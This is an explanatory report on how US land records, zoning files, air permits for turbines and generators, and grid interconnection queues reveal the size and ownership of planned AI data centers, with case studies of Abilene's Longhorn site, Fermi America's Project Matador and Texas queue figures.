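# Permits, utility requests and environmental filings as evidence of new AI data centers

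## How a large AI data center enters the public record

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. In the United States, a company that wants to build a large one needs land, electricity, generators, water and often a tax break, and must ask someone for each. Most of those requests produce a filing, meaning any document about a project that a company submits to a public body or that the body issues in return, such as an application, permit, contract or transcript of testimony. These documents exist for other purposes, such as limiting pollution in the case of an air permit or establishing who owns land in the case of a deed. Read together, they can show that a data center is planned, roughly how large it will be and sometimes who is behind it.

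Well-known examples include the Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by xAI (now SpaceXAI); OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas; and Hyperion, which Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Colossus has gas turbines in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

### What stands on the site

The unit that matters for AI development is the AI cluster, a large group of AI chips linked so they can work on one job, in one data center or in several close together. The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. That is enough power for about 100 American homes, and roughly ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center draws.

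Builders pack the chips close together so that data can move between them quickly, but this concentrates the heat. A liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large machines outdoors. Some sites use chillers, which work like refrigerators and blow the heat into the air. Others use cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates.

A large AI data center has a substation, which receives power from the grid, near its data halls. It usually also has long rows of diesel generators in case the main supply fails. Plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 generators. Some sites also have a gas-fired power plant. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group finds and measures sites, treats cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation as the features that together distinguish an AI data center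 from a warehouse. Much of the paperwork comes from this equipment, since engines and turbines need air permits, a substation has to be arranged with a utility, and cooling may need a water permit.

Developers describe these sites in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) because electricity is the main constraint on them. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that energy costs little next to the chips, so a company that can afford the hardware can probably afford to run it, but grid connections are in short supply. One gigawatt would serve around a million American homes, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies have responded by generating their own power. xAI used gas turbines to start a 140 MW data center in 122 days, and the plan for Abilene was to begin on gas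 turbines at the site and connect to the grid later.

### Facility power, IT power and on-site generation

Facility power is the most electricity the whole site can draw. IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment, which includes the chips and the switches and storage around them. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

The ratio of facility power to IT power at peak is called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 1,000 MW of facility power would then have about 830 MW of IT power at the lower ratio and about 710 MW at the higher. The difference is nearly as large as the whole data center that xAI started in 122 days, so it matters whether a document gives facility power or IT power. The PUE figures that companies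 publish are usually annual averages, which tend to be a little lower than the peak ratio because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

On-site generation means power plants at or near a data center that supply it directly. It is also called behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Unlike a backup generator, which is meant for power failures, an on-site plant may carry the whole load for months or years. Most large sites with their own plant still connect to the grid eventually, so adding a site's turbines to its grid request may count the same demand twice.

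### The order of approvals

"No single agency approves a data center," according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026). Many reviews run at the same time, and the details differ by state. The table gives the usual sequence.

| Step | Typical record | Who holds it | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Deed, land survey | County | Open to anyone through the county |
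| Zoning | Rezoning or special use application, minutes of hearings | City or county planning body | Agendas and minutes often online; often no hearing if the code already allows data centers |
| Tax incentives | Abatement agreement, state subsidy award | City or county; state agency | Local votes in open meetings, some negotiations closed; most states do not name recipients |
| Grid power | Request to connect, service contract | Utility and grid operator; state utility commission for some contracts | Requests mostly closed; commission cases in a public docket |
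| Air permit | Application, draft permit, final permit | State or local air agency | Drafts open to comment where the rules require it; other papers online or on request |
| Stormwater and water | Notice of intent, water-right application, discharge permit | State environmental and water agencies | Stormwater coverage often without project notice; water rights and individual discharge permits usually with notice |
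| Building | Building and grading permits, fire review | City or county offices | Online in many places, on request elsewhere |
| Permission to operate | Certificate of occupancy, approval to energize, operating air permit for large polluters | Building office; utility or grid operator; air agency | Mixed; approvals to energize often public only as totals |

The land purchase comes first. In Texas, most deeds and surveys are available through the county (The Texas Tribune, 2026), but the buyer named on the deed may be a shell company set up to keep the real owner's name off it. How much the public then learns depends heavily on the zoning code. Some places allow data centers "by right", meaning a project that meets the written standards can proceed without a discretionary vote. Fairfax County, Virginia, does this in certain industrial and commercial zones, while Harrisonburg, Virginia, dropped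 its by-right rule and now requires a special use permit (National League of Cities, 2025). Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so a site outside city limits may never face a zoning decision.

Rezoning can also be slow. Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) puts it at 12 to 24 months in that state, plus 6 to 9 months for the site plan and only 1 or 2 for the building permit. The largest AI sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so in a place like Maryland the local file could open as long before construction starts as the construction itself takes.

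A tax abatement is an agreement by a local government to waive part of a project's property tax. Texas cities and counties vote on these in public meetings, although they may hold some earlier negotiations in private. State subsidies are harder to follow. At least 36 states offer them specifically for data centers, but only 11 disclose which companies benefit, according to a count by the watchdog group Good Jobs First reported in Stateline's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* (2025). The 11 include Texas but not Louisiana, Tennessee or Mississippi.

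A load interconnection request is a customer's application to draw a stated amount of electricity from the grid. It would be the most useful document to an outsider, but it is the hardest to get. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, publishes totals, and one of its charts merges any category with fewer than five customers to protect their data. A contract between a utility and a large customer may appear later in a docket, the state utility commission's numbered public file for a case. Even then, outsiders have to know to look for it. Utah's law on loads of 100 MW or more, for example, requires no notice or comment period for individual contracts, and some projects with private power plants barely involve the commission.

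Texas may soon learn more from an audit that Governor Greg Abbott ordered in August 2026. It covers every data center request in the queue, the list of applications that ERCOT has not yet settled. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects could lose access to the grid if they fail to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT aims to file its findings on December 10.

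State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers, under programs that must meet federal minimum standards, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. A data center can need a permit for its backup diesel engines alone. In Utah the threshold is five tons a year of a common pollutant, and the agency must then open its draft decision to comment for at least 30 days. A power plant on the site may also need approval from the state utility commission. Minnesota requires a certificate of need and a site permit from its commission for non-renewable plants above 50 MW, according to Minnesota Business First Stop's *Minnesota Data Center Regulatory Guide*.

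Companies currently need an air permit, in general, before they begin construction, so the permit is an early sign of a project. In May 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed letting companies without a permit build the parts of a facility that emit nothing, as Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026) describes. The EPA still listed the change as a proposal on October 1. If it takes effect, companies could be building data halls while the air agency is still reviewing the generators.

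Water records are patchier. In Utah, a builder who disturbs an acre or more of ground generally files a notice of intent for coverage under a general stormwater permit, with no separate public notice for the project. A company that applies for its own water right must go through public notice and a 20-day protest period, but one that buys water from an existing provider usually needs no state review of water rights. Minnesota offers early talks to projects that need more than 100 million gallons of water a year, and it keeps what companies submit in those talks non-public until environmental review or permitting starts.

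The building permit file appears late in the process and is often detailed. Besides floor plans, it may cover fuel tanks, batteries and emergency power, which local fire officials have to inspect. After construction, the building office issues a certificate of occupancy, the utility or grid operator clears the site to take power, and a large polluter also needs an operating permit for its emissions.

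Accounts differ on how much of this record the public can read. Epoch AI reports that local governments typically run online permit databases with many documents open to the public. UC Davis' *Landscapes in Crisis* describes a project on data centers in 12 states, which found that permitting documents are typically not publicly available and that records requests can take a long time. The accounts probably differ partly because the searches had different aims. Epoch AI looks for documents about particular large sites that it has already located, and it needs only one good document per site, while the Davis students set out to learn how permitting works across whole states. Both accounts agree that access depends on the place, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites have no permits online.

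### Planned, permitted, built and running capacity

A headline figure such as "a 2 GW data center" can mean any of four kinds of capacity. Planned capacity is what a company has announced or applied for. Permitted capacity is what a public body has allowed. Built capacity is what stands on the site with its power and cooling in place, and running capacity is what the site is using.

Texas figures show how much requested, approved and running capacity can differ. ERCOT (2026) counted about 474 GW of large loads seeking connection in June, some 90% of them data centers. In ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), from March, only 9,042 MW had approval to energize, and those customers' monthly peaks totaled 3,883 MW. The approved loads include customers other than data centers, so the figures are a guide to proportion and not a count of AI sites. Running capacity also depends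 on how it is measured. The April report, summarized in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, put energized load at 5.9 GW, but ERCOT defines that category by each customer's highest recorded draw. Epoch AI estimates that even a finished AI data center typically averages only 60–80% of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Data center plans can shrink or be delayed. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight data center in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. Large sites also open in stages. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* expected the first phase of Hyperion in January 2028 but could not give a completion date for the whole site. Announcements often leave out which stage a figure belongs to. The steps do not always happen in order either, since xAI may have installed gas turbines in Memphis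 before it had permits for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of Colossus and of a site in the United Arab Emirates, found inconsistencies, and advises against relying on permits and company statements alone.

### Who reads the files

Residents read permits and filings to find out what fuel a nearby data center will burn, how much water it will use and how much tax it will pay. Journalists read them too, and the Pulitzer Center's *How To Investigate Data Centers’ Impacts* (2026) is a guide for reporters. Commercial trackers work on a larger scale. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a search through environmental permits, investor presentations and local news, in which one permit might lead to another 20 projects on the developer's website.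 Governments want to know how much electricity the grid will have to deliver, and AI companies want to know what their competitors are building.

That last interest would become more serious if the competitors had made promises to each other. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for limits on its pace (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Later that month, six US companies signed a joint commitment with the White House that centers on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies are due to hire their auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

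If rival developers agreed to limit large training runs, the long computations that produce new models, or to declare them in advance, each would want a way to check on the others without relying on their word. A cluster big enough to matter needs a great deal of power, and in the United States that much is hard to get without leaving records in several offices. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, include building permits among the possible ways to find hidden computing capacity, but warn that smaller facilities leave fewer traces. Permits also describe only buildings and equipment, while an agreement on training runs would cover what the chips inside are doing.

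## What air permits for turbines and generators disclose

Turbines and engines that power data centers release nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and fine particles when they burn gas or diesel. To get an air permit, a company has to tell the agency which machines it will use, what they will burn and for how long. For a site with its own power plant, this information is a fairly full description of the power supply.

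### Potential to emit and the 250-ton threshold

The agency starts from the equipment's potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release in a year at full permitted use. For one machine and one pollutant the sum is simple:

potential to emit (tons a year) = emission rate (pounds an hour) × permitted hours a year ÷ 2,000

Suppose a turbine emits 10 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. If it may run all 8,760 hours of the year, its potential to emit is 43.8 tons, and the total for ten such turbines is 438 tons. If the company accepts a binding cap of 4,000 hours a year per turbine, the total for the same ten turbines drops to 200 tons.

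That drop could change the permitting procedure. In areas that meet federal air standards, many kinds of plant are major sources if they could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, and major sources must go through full federal review with public comment. Plants below the threshold are minor sources and get a less demanding permit. The threshold is lower for some kinds of plant and in some places with poor air.

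Emissions figures in air permits often fall just below a regulatory threshold. *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, found that a CyrusOne data center in Whitney, Texas, had estimated emissions of 249.1 tons a year. A Vantage site near San Antonio, where the threshold is 100 tons, had permission for 99.8. A figure that close to the threshold is a poor guide to the site's size, because the company may have chosen its equipment, pollution controls or operating hours to stay under it.

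### What a full review involves

Fermi America, a developer co-founded by former US energy secretary Rick Perry, went through a full review for a gas plant near Amarillo. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's air agency, describes the steps in its *Executive Director's Response to Public Comment*. TCEQ received the application on August 1, 2025, and Fermi published a first notice in English and Spanish newspapers on August 27. A second notice, with the agency's preliminary decision, followed on November 4. TCEQ held a public meeting on December 4 and closed the comment period the same day.

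Fermi also had to model how its pollution would spread. The first test compares the highest predicted ground-level concentration with a cutoff below which the agency asks for no further study. For nitrogen dioxide, the predicted concentration was 39 micrograms per cubic meter over an hour, above the cutoff of 7.5. Fermi then ran a fuller model that included other polluters in the area and the existing background level. It predicted 138 micrograms, below the federal limit of 188.

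The company must also use the best available control technology, meaning proven methods that the agency considers technically practical and economically reasonable. These can include equipment that cleans the exhaust, a numerical limit on emissions or a restriction on how the plant operates. After TCEQ answers the comments, people the permit would personally affect have 30 days to request a contested case hearing.

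Minor air permits in Texas require no environmental study, public notice or comment period, according to experts whom Floodlight interviewed. They still generate records, and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality posts pending applications for some of them online, but a neighbor would have to know to look.

Large polluters need a separate operating permit, called a Title V permit after the relevant part of the Clean Air Act. It gathers the rules that apply to a site into one document. The usual threshold is emissions of 100 tons a year, so a plant can be a minor source when the company builds it and still need a Title V permit to run, as happened with the Abilene turbines.

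### The January 2025 application at Abilene

In January 2025, days after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, Business Insider reported on an application for ten gas turbines in Abilene. The plant could supply up to 360.5 MW and cost up to $500 million, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The address matched that of Project Ludicrous, a Crusoe development that many people already believed was the first Stargate site.

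This was a Title V application. Floodlight reports that the developers had obtained minor permits for the turbines in 2024, so the state had allowed the turbines before the disclosure that made news.

**Equipment and megawatts.** The central part of an application is a list of machines. The list that TCEQ (2025) published for Abilene includes five Titan 350 turbines from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, five LM2500 turbines from GE Vernova, 18 Caterpillar diesel generators and 18 fuel tanks. It gives each generator's rating (2, 2.5 or 3 MW) but only the model names of the turbines. A later request to amend the turbines' permit, also published by TCEQ, rates each LM2500 at 34.1 MW. The five LM2500s therefore account for 170.5 MW of the roughly 360 MW total, which leaves 38 MW for each Titan. An outsider who knows the models and counts can usually work out the capacity from the manufacturers'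 ratings, even if the application omits the total.

**Hours of use.** Permitted hours are a maximum, and a company may plan to use far fewer. The Abilene turbines are permitted to run continuously, and the January filings described them as "primary and backup power." Crusoe later told Floodlight that it would use them only for backup. The two descriptions may refer to different stages, since Cleanview reports that the turbines would become the reserve once the grid connection was live. The amendment request would also let the five LM2500s burn diesel for up to 200 hours in any 12 months.

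Filings for Abilene give coordinates to five decimal places, but they are less exact than that suggests. TCEQ told critics of the Fermi project that the coordinates in its database mark only a plant's general location. The plot plan, a scale drawing submitted with the application, shows the footprint and property boundary. Epoch AI also finds blueprints and the number of planned buildings in some permit applications.

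**Owner and contacts.** The January applicant was Abilene DC I, LLC. In June 2025 the application passed to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. Neither name includes Crusoe, OpenAI or Stargate, but the environmental consultant who sent the transfer letter, Meszaros (2025), *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, copied in two employees of Crusoe Energy Systems. A Title V application also needs certification from a responsible official, someone senior enough to vouch for its accuracy, which gives outsiders another name to look up.

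The most reliable link between these papers is the registration number that TCEQ gives each site. Abilene's, RN112029061, stays the same from one applicant to the next. The site's registered name, Longhorn Data Center, has not changed either. TCEQ's draft *Federal Operating Permit* also puts Longhorn in the industry class for data processing and hosting, so a search by industry could find it without a company name.

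An air permit may not reveal who owns the data center when another company owns the power plant. VoltaGrid, which builds on-site power plants, applied to run gas engines on the edge of Abilene for what a separate TCEQ *Plain Language Summary* calls "a nearby data center." The plant has its own registration number, and the summary does not identify the data center's owner.

Dates are the least certain details in air permit files. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*, a page in a database of the world's power plants, draws on the TCEQ files and lists 2026 as the planned start for the first ten turbines. Such dates depend partly on getting the permit. In New Jersey, Nebius has agreed to deliver computing capacity to Microsoft in nine stages, and seven of them rely on a 400 MW gas plant for which Nebius was struggling to get an air permit, according to Cleanview.

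### The Longhorn expansion

Crusoe Energy Systems has since applied to add a much larger plant at the same coordinates. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, the one-page notice meant for the public, lists the applicant, the location and the tons of each pollutant. It omits the megawatts and the number of turbines, so readers could easily miss the plant's scale.

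The emissions show that this is a major project. Crusoe proposes 760 tons of nitrogen oxides and 870 tons of carbon monoxide a year, and three other entries on the list also exceed 250 tons. One of the application's reference numbers begins with PSD, for "prevention of significant deterioration," the federal review program for major sources in areas with acceptable air. That prefix makes it quick to pick out the big projects in a long list of Texas permits. But tonnage alone is a weak measure of megawatts, because the catalysts Crusoe plans to fit would cut emissions without a matching cut in output.

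Finding the size requires reading the application. Global Energy Monitor did so and lists 1,398 MW of new gas turbines and 190.9 MW of diesel generators, planned for 2027. Floodlight counted 41 new turbines. That works out to 34.1 MW per turbine, which matches the rating of the LM2500 turbines already on the site, so the two readings support each other.

The generator counts fit less well, and Floodlight may have swapped the numbers of existing and proposed generators. It reports 62 existing generators and 18 proposed ones, while the January 2025 list has 18. If 18 new generators supplied 190.9 MW, each would produce 10.6 MW, more than three times as much as the largest generator on that list. If there were 62 new generators, each would produce a plausible 3.1 MW.

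Crusoe's purchases can also be compared with its permits. Cleanview lists up to 29 LM2500 turbines for Abilene, ten ordered in December 2024 and 19 in June 2025. The existing permit and the proposed one would together cover 46 turbines of about that size. Some of the 46 may be another model, since Global Energy Monitor lists a second type for the expansion, but the application may also include turbines that Crusoe never buys. As of July 2026, the public comment periods for the expansion had not yet started.

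A figure's reliability also depends on which document it comes from. TCEQ warns that its plain-language summaries may change during review and do not bind the applicant. What the company states in the application, including equipment and emission rates, becomes an enforceable part of the permit. During the Fermi review, commenters complained that the site plan in the company's investor filings did not match the one it had given TCEQ. The TCEQ version is stronger evidence of what Fermi may build.

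### Fermi America's permit without a tenant

On February 25, 2026, TCEQ approved 93 gas turbines for Fermi's Project Matador. *Texas approves data center behemoth’s massive gas power play* (Plautz, 2026) puts their capacity at more than 5 GW, about 14 times that of Abilene's first plant. Fermi puts it at 6 GW.

No tenant had committed to using the power. Fermi had signed a non-binding letter of intent with a prospective tenant in September 2025, and in November the two agreed that the tenant could advance up to $150 million for construction. The tenant ended that agreement on December 11, a week after TCEQ's comment period closed. Fermi had drawn none of the money and lease talks continued, according to Converge Digest's *Fermi faces market turbulence as first Project Matador tenant steps back*. When Fermi announced the permit, it still had to negotiate with tenants and complete its financing,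 and six of its turbines were waiting at the port of Houston, Modern Power Systems reported.

TCEQ had no reason to ask about customers, because it reviews whether the plant would meet air standards and use suitable controls. A project can meet both requirements while its site is still empty. At Abilene, by contrast, construction was well under way when the turbine application became news, and Crusoe had already ordered equipment. A large air permit shows that a company is serious enough to pay for the engineering and modeling. An outsider needs other evidence, such as a lease, turbine deliveries or buildings going up, to tell whether an AI cluster will follow.

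The same caution applies to Pacifico Energy, which won approval shortly before Fermi did for an even larger plant, 7.65 GW, to supply data centers in West Texas.

### Backup generators

Few data centers have a gas plant, but nearly all have diesel generators, so generator permits cover more of the industry than any other air record. Breathe Project, a clean-air group, reports that data centers in Virginia had permits for over 10,500 generators by the end of 2025, totaling 27 GW, or an average of about 2.6 MW each. Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*, a survey of Virginia air permits, found that data centers install the generators in residential areas with almost no public notice or comment.

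The number of machines and their ratings are more useful than the emissions limits, because these engines should rarely run. In Oregon, data centers need to run their generators only about 12 hours a year for maintenance, and the state sets its pollution limits around that routine use, according to OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026).

Builders often size generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so adding up their ratings gives a first estimate of facility power. This estimate tends to overstate what the site draws. Breathe Project estimates that US data centers had 55 GW of diesel capacity in 2024 and used about 200 terawatt-hours of electricity, which works out to an average draw of about 23 GW. The gap is partly due to spare generators and partly because data centers seldom run at full load.

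Estimates based on backup generators can also be too low at the largest AI sites. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and increasingly so at the biggest data centers. One reason is that a company with its own power plant may install few diesel generators. The 18 generators in the January 2025 Abilene application total 43.5 MW, about an eighth of the capacity of the turbines in the same document. An estimate based only on those generators would have made one of the country's largest AI projects look like a fairly ordinary data center.

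### Counting data centers from their generators

Business Insider has made the most systematic use of these records. It asked all 50 states and Washington, DC, for the air permits that cover data centers' backup generators. It took each site's location and owner from the permits and used the number and type of generators to estimate a range for the site's electricity use. It first published the results in 2025, and its update, *See if there's a data center near you with our new interactive tracker* (2026), shows 1,416 data centers built or approved in 45 states and Washington, DC, by the end of 2025.

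If all of these data centers came online, they would use between 224.3 and 358.8 terawatt-hours a year, or a constant draw of roughly 26 to 41 GW, according to Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026). The top of the range is 60% above the bottom, which gives a fair idea of how imprecise generator-based estimates of electricity use are, even across a large sample.

Companies disputed the results, and their objections show where the method errs. Meta said it had 28 US data centers, while Business Insider had counted 38. Meta said some of the extra permits belonged to offices, which Business Insider had included because the permits carried industry codes for data centers. Even if Business Insider was wrong to include them, those buildings account for only 0.2% of its power estimate for Meta. Equinix said it had 79 data centers built or under construction, but the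 permits had revealed only 56. QTS objected that its current electricity use was lower than the estimate, which Business Insider said was a projection of future use.

A more serious problem is that sites with few permitted diesel generators can look smaller than they are. Business Insider acknowledges that its power figures are too low overall, and that for this reason xAI's Memphis complex and Meta's Hyperion look far smaller in its data than they really are. It therefore marks sites with a dedicated power plant separately, and had found at least 20 permits for such plants by the end of 2025.

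In a narrower count for Texas, Floodlight found at least 38 data centers that had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators. Because the count includes only recent approvals of one kind of permit, it provides little information about the roughly 300 data centers already operating in the state.

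## Grid connection requests and why queues overstate what will be built

An air permit can describe the power plant on a data center's site in detail, but the developers of most large sites also want power from the grid. To get it, a customer files a load interconnection request with the local utility. In Texas, these requests now add up to about five times the most power the state's main grid has ever delivered.

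A request is easy to confuse with other records. A generator's interconnection request is a request to supply electricity to the grid rather than draw it. A load forecast is a utility's or grid operator's estimate of future demand, and it usually includes only part of what customers have requested. A service agreement is a signed contract in which the customer commits to pay and the utility commits to deliver power. Energization is the date the utility switches the power on.

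Even an energized site may use little power for a while. Utilities in PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, reported that many data centers start far below their full demand and increase toward it over time. Their comments appear in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, a June 2026 order to PJM from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission.

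### From inquiry to energization

The procedure differs by utility. The table shows the usual order, with fees from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. FERC approved SPP's rules for large loads in January 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Money involved | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | A developer asks whether a site could get power | Usually little or none | Usually nothing |
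| Application | The customer states the size, place and timing of its demand | $10,000 fee, non-refundable | Totals at most |
| Studies | The utility and grid operator check whether the network can carry the load | $100,000 deposit; another $200,000 for some sites; the local utility may ask for a further $25,000 | Sometimes a new line or substation in a grid plan |
| Agreement | The customer signs for a level of service | Often a guarantee or minimum payments | Some contracts, in regulators' dockets |
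| Construction | The utility builds the connection and any upgrades | Depends on the upgrades | Visible work on the ground |
| Energization | The site receives approval to draw power | Regular bills begin | In Texas, totals |

The extra $200,000 covers a simulation of how the site would react to very brief electrical disturbances. Large computing sites can change their demand suddenly, which can disrupt voltage on nearby lines. At the end of the studies, the customer learns what equipment the connection needs, roughly what it will cost and how long it will take.

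How long grid upgrades will take often decides whether a project goes ahead. A data center may take only one or two years to build, according to comments that FERC cites, but major grid upgrades can take much longer. As a partial solution, SPP lets a large customer that accepts interruptions draw power for up to seven years before the upgrades are ready. Other companies build their own power plants, which is one reason a queue can understate demand as well as overstate it.

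### What outsiders can see

Federal rules require grid operators to publish their generator queues, listing each proposed power plant's size, county, point of connection and status, although they can leave out an applicant's name until the applicant signs an agreement. By contrast, utilities and grid operators mostly publish totals for large power users and withhold the customers' names.

PJM has no single queue of large loads to publish, because each customer applies to the utility that owns the local lines, and each utility runs its own process. The utility then usually deals with PJM on the customer's behalf, so PJM's paperwork may name the utility rather than the customer.

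The equipment a data center needs is easier to find. PJM posts a list of planned grid upgrades with their cost, status and main purpose, such as load growth, and utilities present local projects to PJM committees for comment. A new high-voltage substation in a rural area with no other obvious customer would be a good clue to a data center. However, FERC notes that the list does not appear to separate upgrades for large loads from the rest. Buckeye, one of the commenters, said that about 10 GW of growth in PJM's Dominion zone, mainly from data centers, was followed by roughly $12 billion of transmission investment.

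A generator's request can also reveal a large power user. SPP has a fast process for power plants that will serve one particular large load no more than two substations away, so anyone who found such a request would know that a large customer was planning to connect nearby.

Signed agreements can reveal even more. Several utilities have filed contracts with FERC in which large customers guarantee minimum payments toward the grid, and one commenter described such an agreement between AES Ohio and Amazon. In its June order, FERC found that utilities should file these contracts whenever the payments count toward federally regulated transmission costs. Disputes also reveal company names. In August, Howland (2026) reported on FERC filings in which Microsoft and the developer PowerHouse Hillwood contested the terms for planned data centers in Wisconsin and Illinois. Other contracts become public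 at state commissions, as Entergy's arrangements for Meta did in Louisiana.

### The size of the queues

ERCOT's June queue count of 474 GW is the largest figure in circulation. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reported 438 GW the same month. The 36 GW difference is more than all the data center growth that PJM expects from 2024 to 2030. ERCOT's record peak demand, set on July 22, is 91.1 GW.

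Much of the Texas total comes from requests to Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area. On September 30 it had 795 requests from large users, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), an analysis of grid backlogs. Data centers requested 293 GW and industry 19 GW. Together, that is more than nine times the most Oncor's network has ever carried, 33.3 GW.

PJM's best-known figure is a forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW. In January 2026 it lowered the estimate for 2030 by 875 MW after improving its methods. Data centers make up around 90% of the ERCOT queue, so their requests in Texas come to about 14 times the growth PJM expects from them. That ratio is almost useless for comparing the two regions, because ERCOT was counting applications and PJM was estimating what would be running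 by 2030.

Utilities' own forecasts can also change quickly. ComEd, which serves northern Illinois, asked PJM to allow for 11 GW of extra large-load demand by 2040, up from the 5 GW it had asked for a year earlier. AES Ohio told FERC that it expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak. Utilities apply some judgment to these figures, so they are better evidence than a raw count of requests, but a utility that earns money by building lines has reason to be optimistic.

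### Speculative and duplicate requests

Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data center and applies to four utilities because it does not know which can supply power first. Each utility records a 500 MW request, so the project adds 2,000 MW to the combined queues, although the developer will build at most 500 MW. If the project has an even chance of going ahead, its expected size is 250 MW, an eighth of what the queues show.

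When one of the four utilities offers a contract, the developer drops the other requests and the queues shrink by 1,500 MW, even though no data center has been canceled. A sharp rise or fall in a queue is therefore weak evidence that companies are building more or less. Outsiders cannot easily correct for duplicate requests, because they would need the customers' names to match them.

Unlike a duplicate, a speculative request may have no real project behind it. A developer without a tenant, financing or even firm rights to the land may still apply, because a site with a good prospect of getting power is worth more to a buyer. At SPP's rates, four applications would require at most about $1.3 million in fees and deposits. The first gas plant at Abilene was expected to cost up to $500 million, so applying to several utilities would add little to the cost of a project that size.

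James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said in November that queues were overstated across the country and especially in Texas, and blamed speculation by developers, as Howland reports in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (2026). His remark is more persuasive because Vistra sells electricity and generally benefits when investors expect demand to soar. Data center companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Crusoe, have also complained about speculation, telling FERC that clearer study rules, proof of readiness or penalties would deter it. They have an interest in such measures, since a large upfront payment would burden a small speculator more than it would burden Amazon.

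Utilities spend time studying projects that will never be built. Their studies for genuine customers can also be wrong, because they assume that these projects will be drawing power nearby. If a utility builds equipment for a customer that never arrives, other customers may have to pay for it.

### How much of the queue becomes real

Measuring the success rate properly would require following a group of requests until every project had either opened or been abandoned. Most large data center requests are too recent for that. The longest record is for power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 13% of the cohort that applied between 2000 and 2020 had been built, according to Nexithon Technologies. Power plants fail for reasons of their own, including low electricity prices and expensive grid upgrades, so the figure is only a rough guide to data centers, but it shows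 how far a queue can overstate construction even when the projects are public and have had years to finish.

For large loads, the best available figures are snapshots from Texas. ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW to energize by March, about 2% of the 474 GW in its June queue. It counted 5.9 GW as energized in April, a little over 1% of that queue. Neither percentage is a forecast of how many requests will succeed, because a data center that applied last spring could still open in 2028.

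Oncor's figures give a better idea of how many projects are fairly advanced. The utility submitted 45 GW to Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint review of large customers, which is 14% of the 312 GW in Oncor's queue. About 10 GW of the 45 GW was already energized and may no longer have been in the queue. Without it, the share is 11%. ERCOT provisionally classified 24 GW, including the energized part, as base load, which the review takes as given. It still has to study how the grid would cope with the other 21 GW.

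Even figures for "energized" load may not be comparable. Oncor's 10 GW is well above the 5.9 GW that ERCOT had counted across its whole system in April. Some sites have probably switched on since then, but Oncor's figure may also include the full amount each customer signed up for, whereas ERCOT used the highest demand it had recorded.

If data center requests total 300 GW, a reasonable starting guess is that a tenth of that, about 30 GW, represents advanced projects, though the share is likely to vary a good deal by utility. This estimate can't be used to determine whether a particular 500 MW request is real. A signed agreement with money behind it is far stronger evidence of that than a place in the queue.

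### Texas Senate Bill 6 and the state audit

Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, applies to customers that want 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar request that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. In the four-utility example, the disclosure would let officials recognize that some of the 2,000 MW belongs to the same project. The information goes to the utility, and the law keeps customer-specific details confidential, so the public benefits mainly from more accurate totals.

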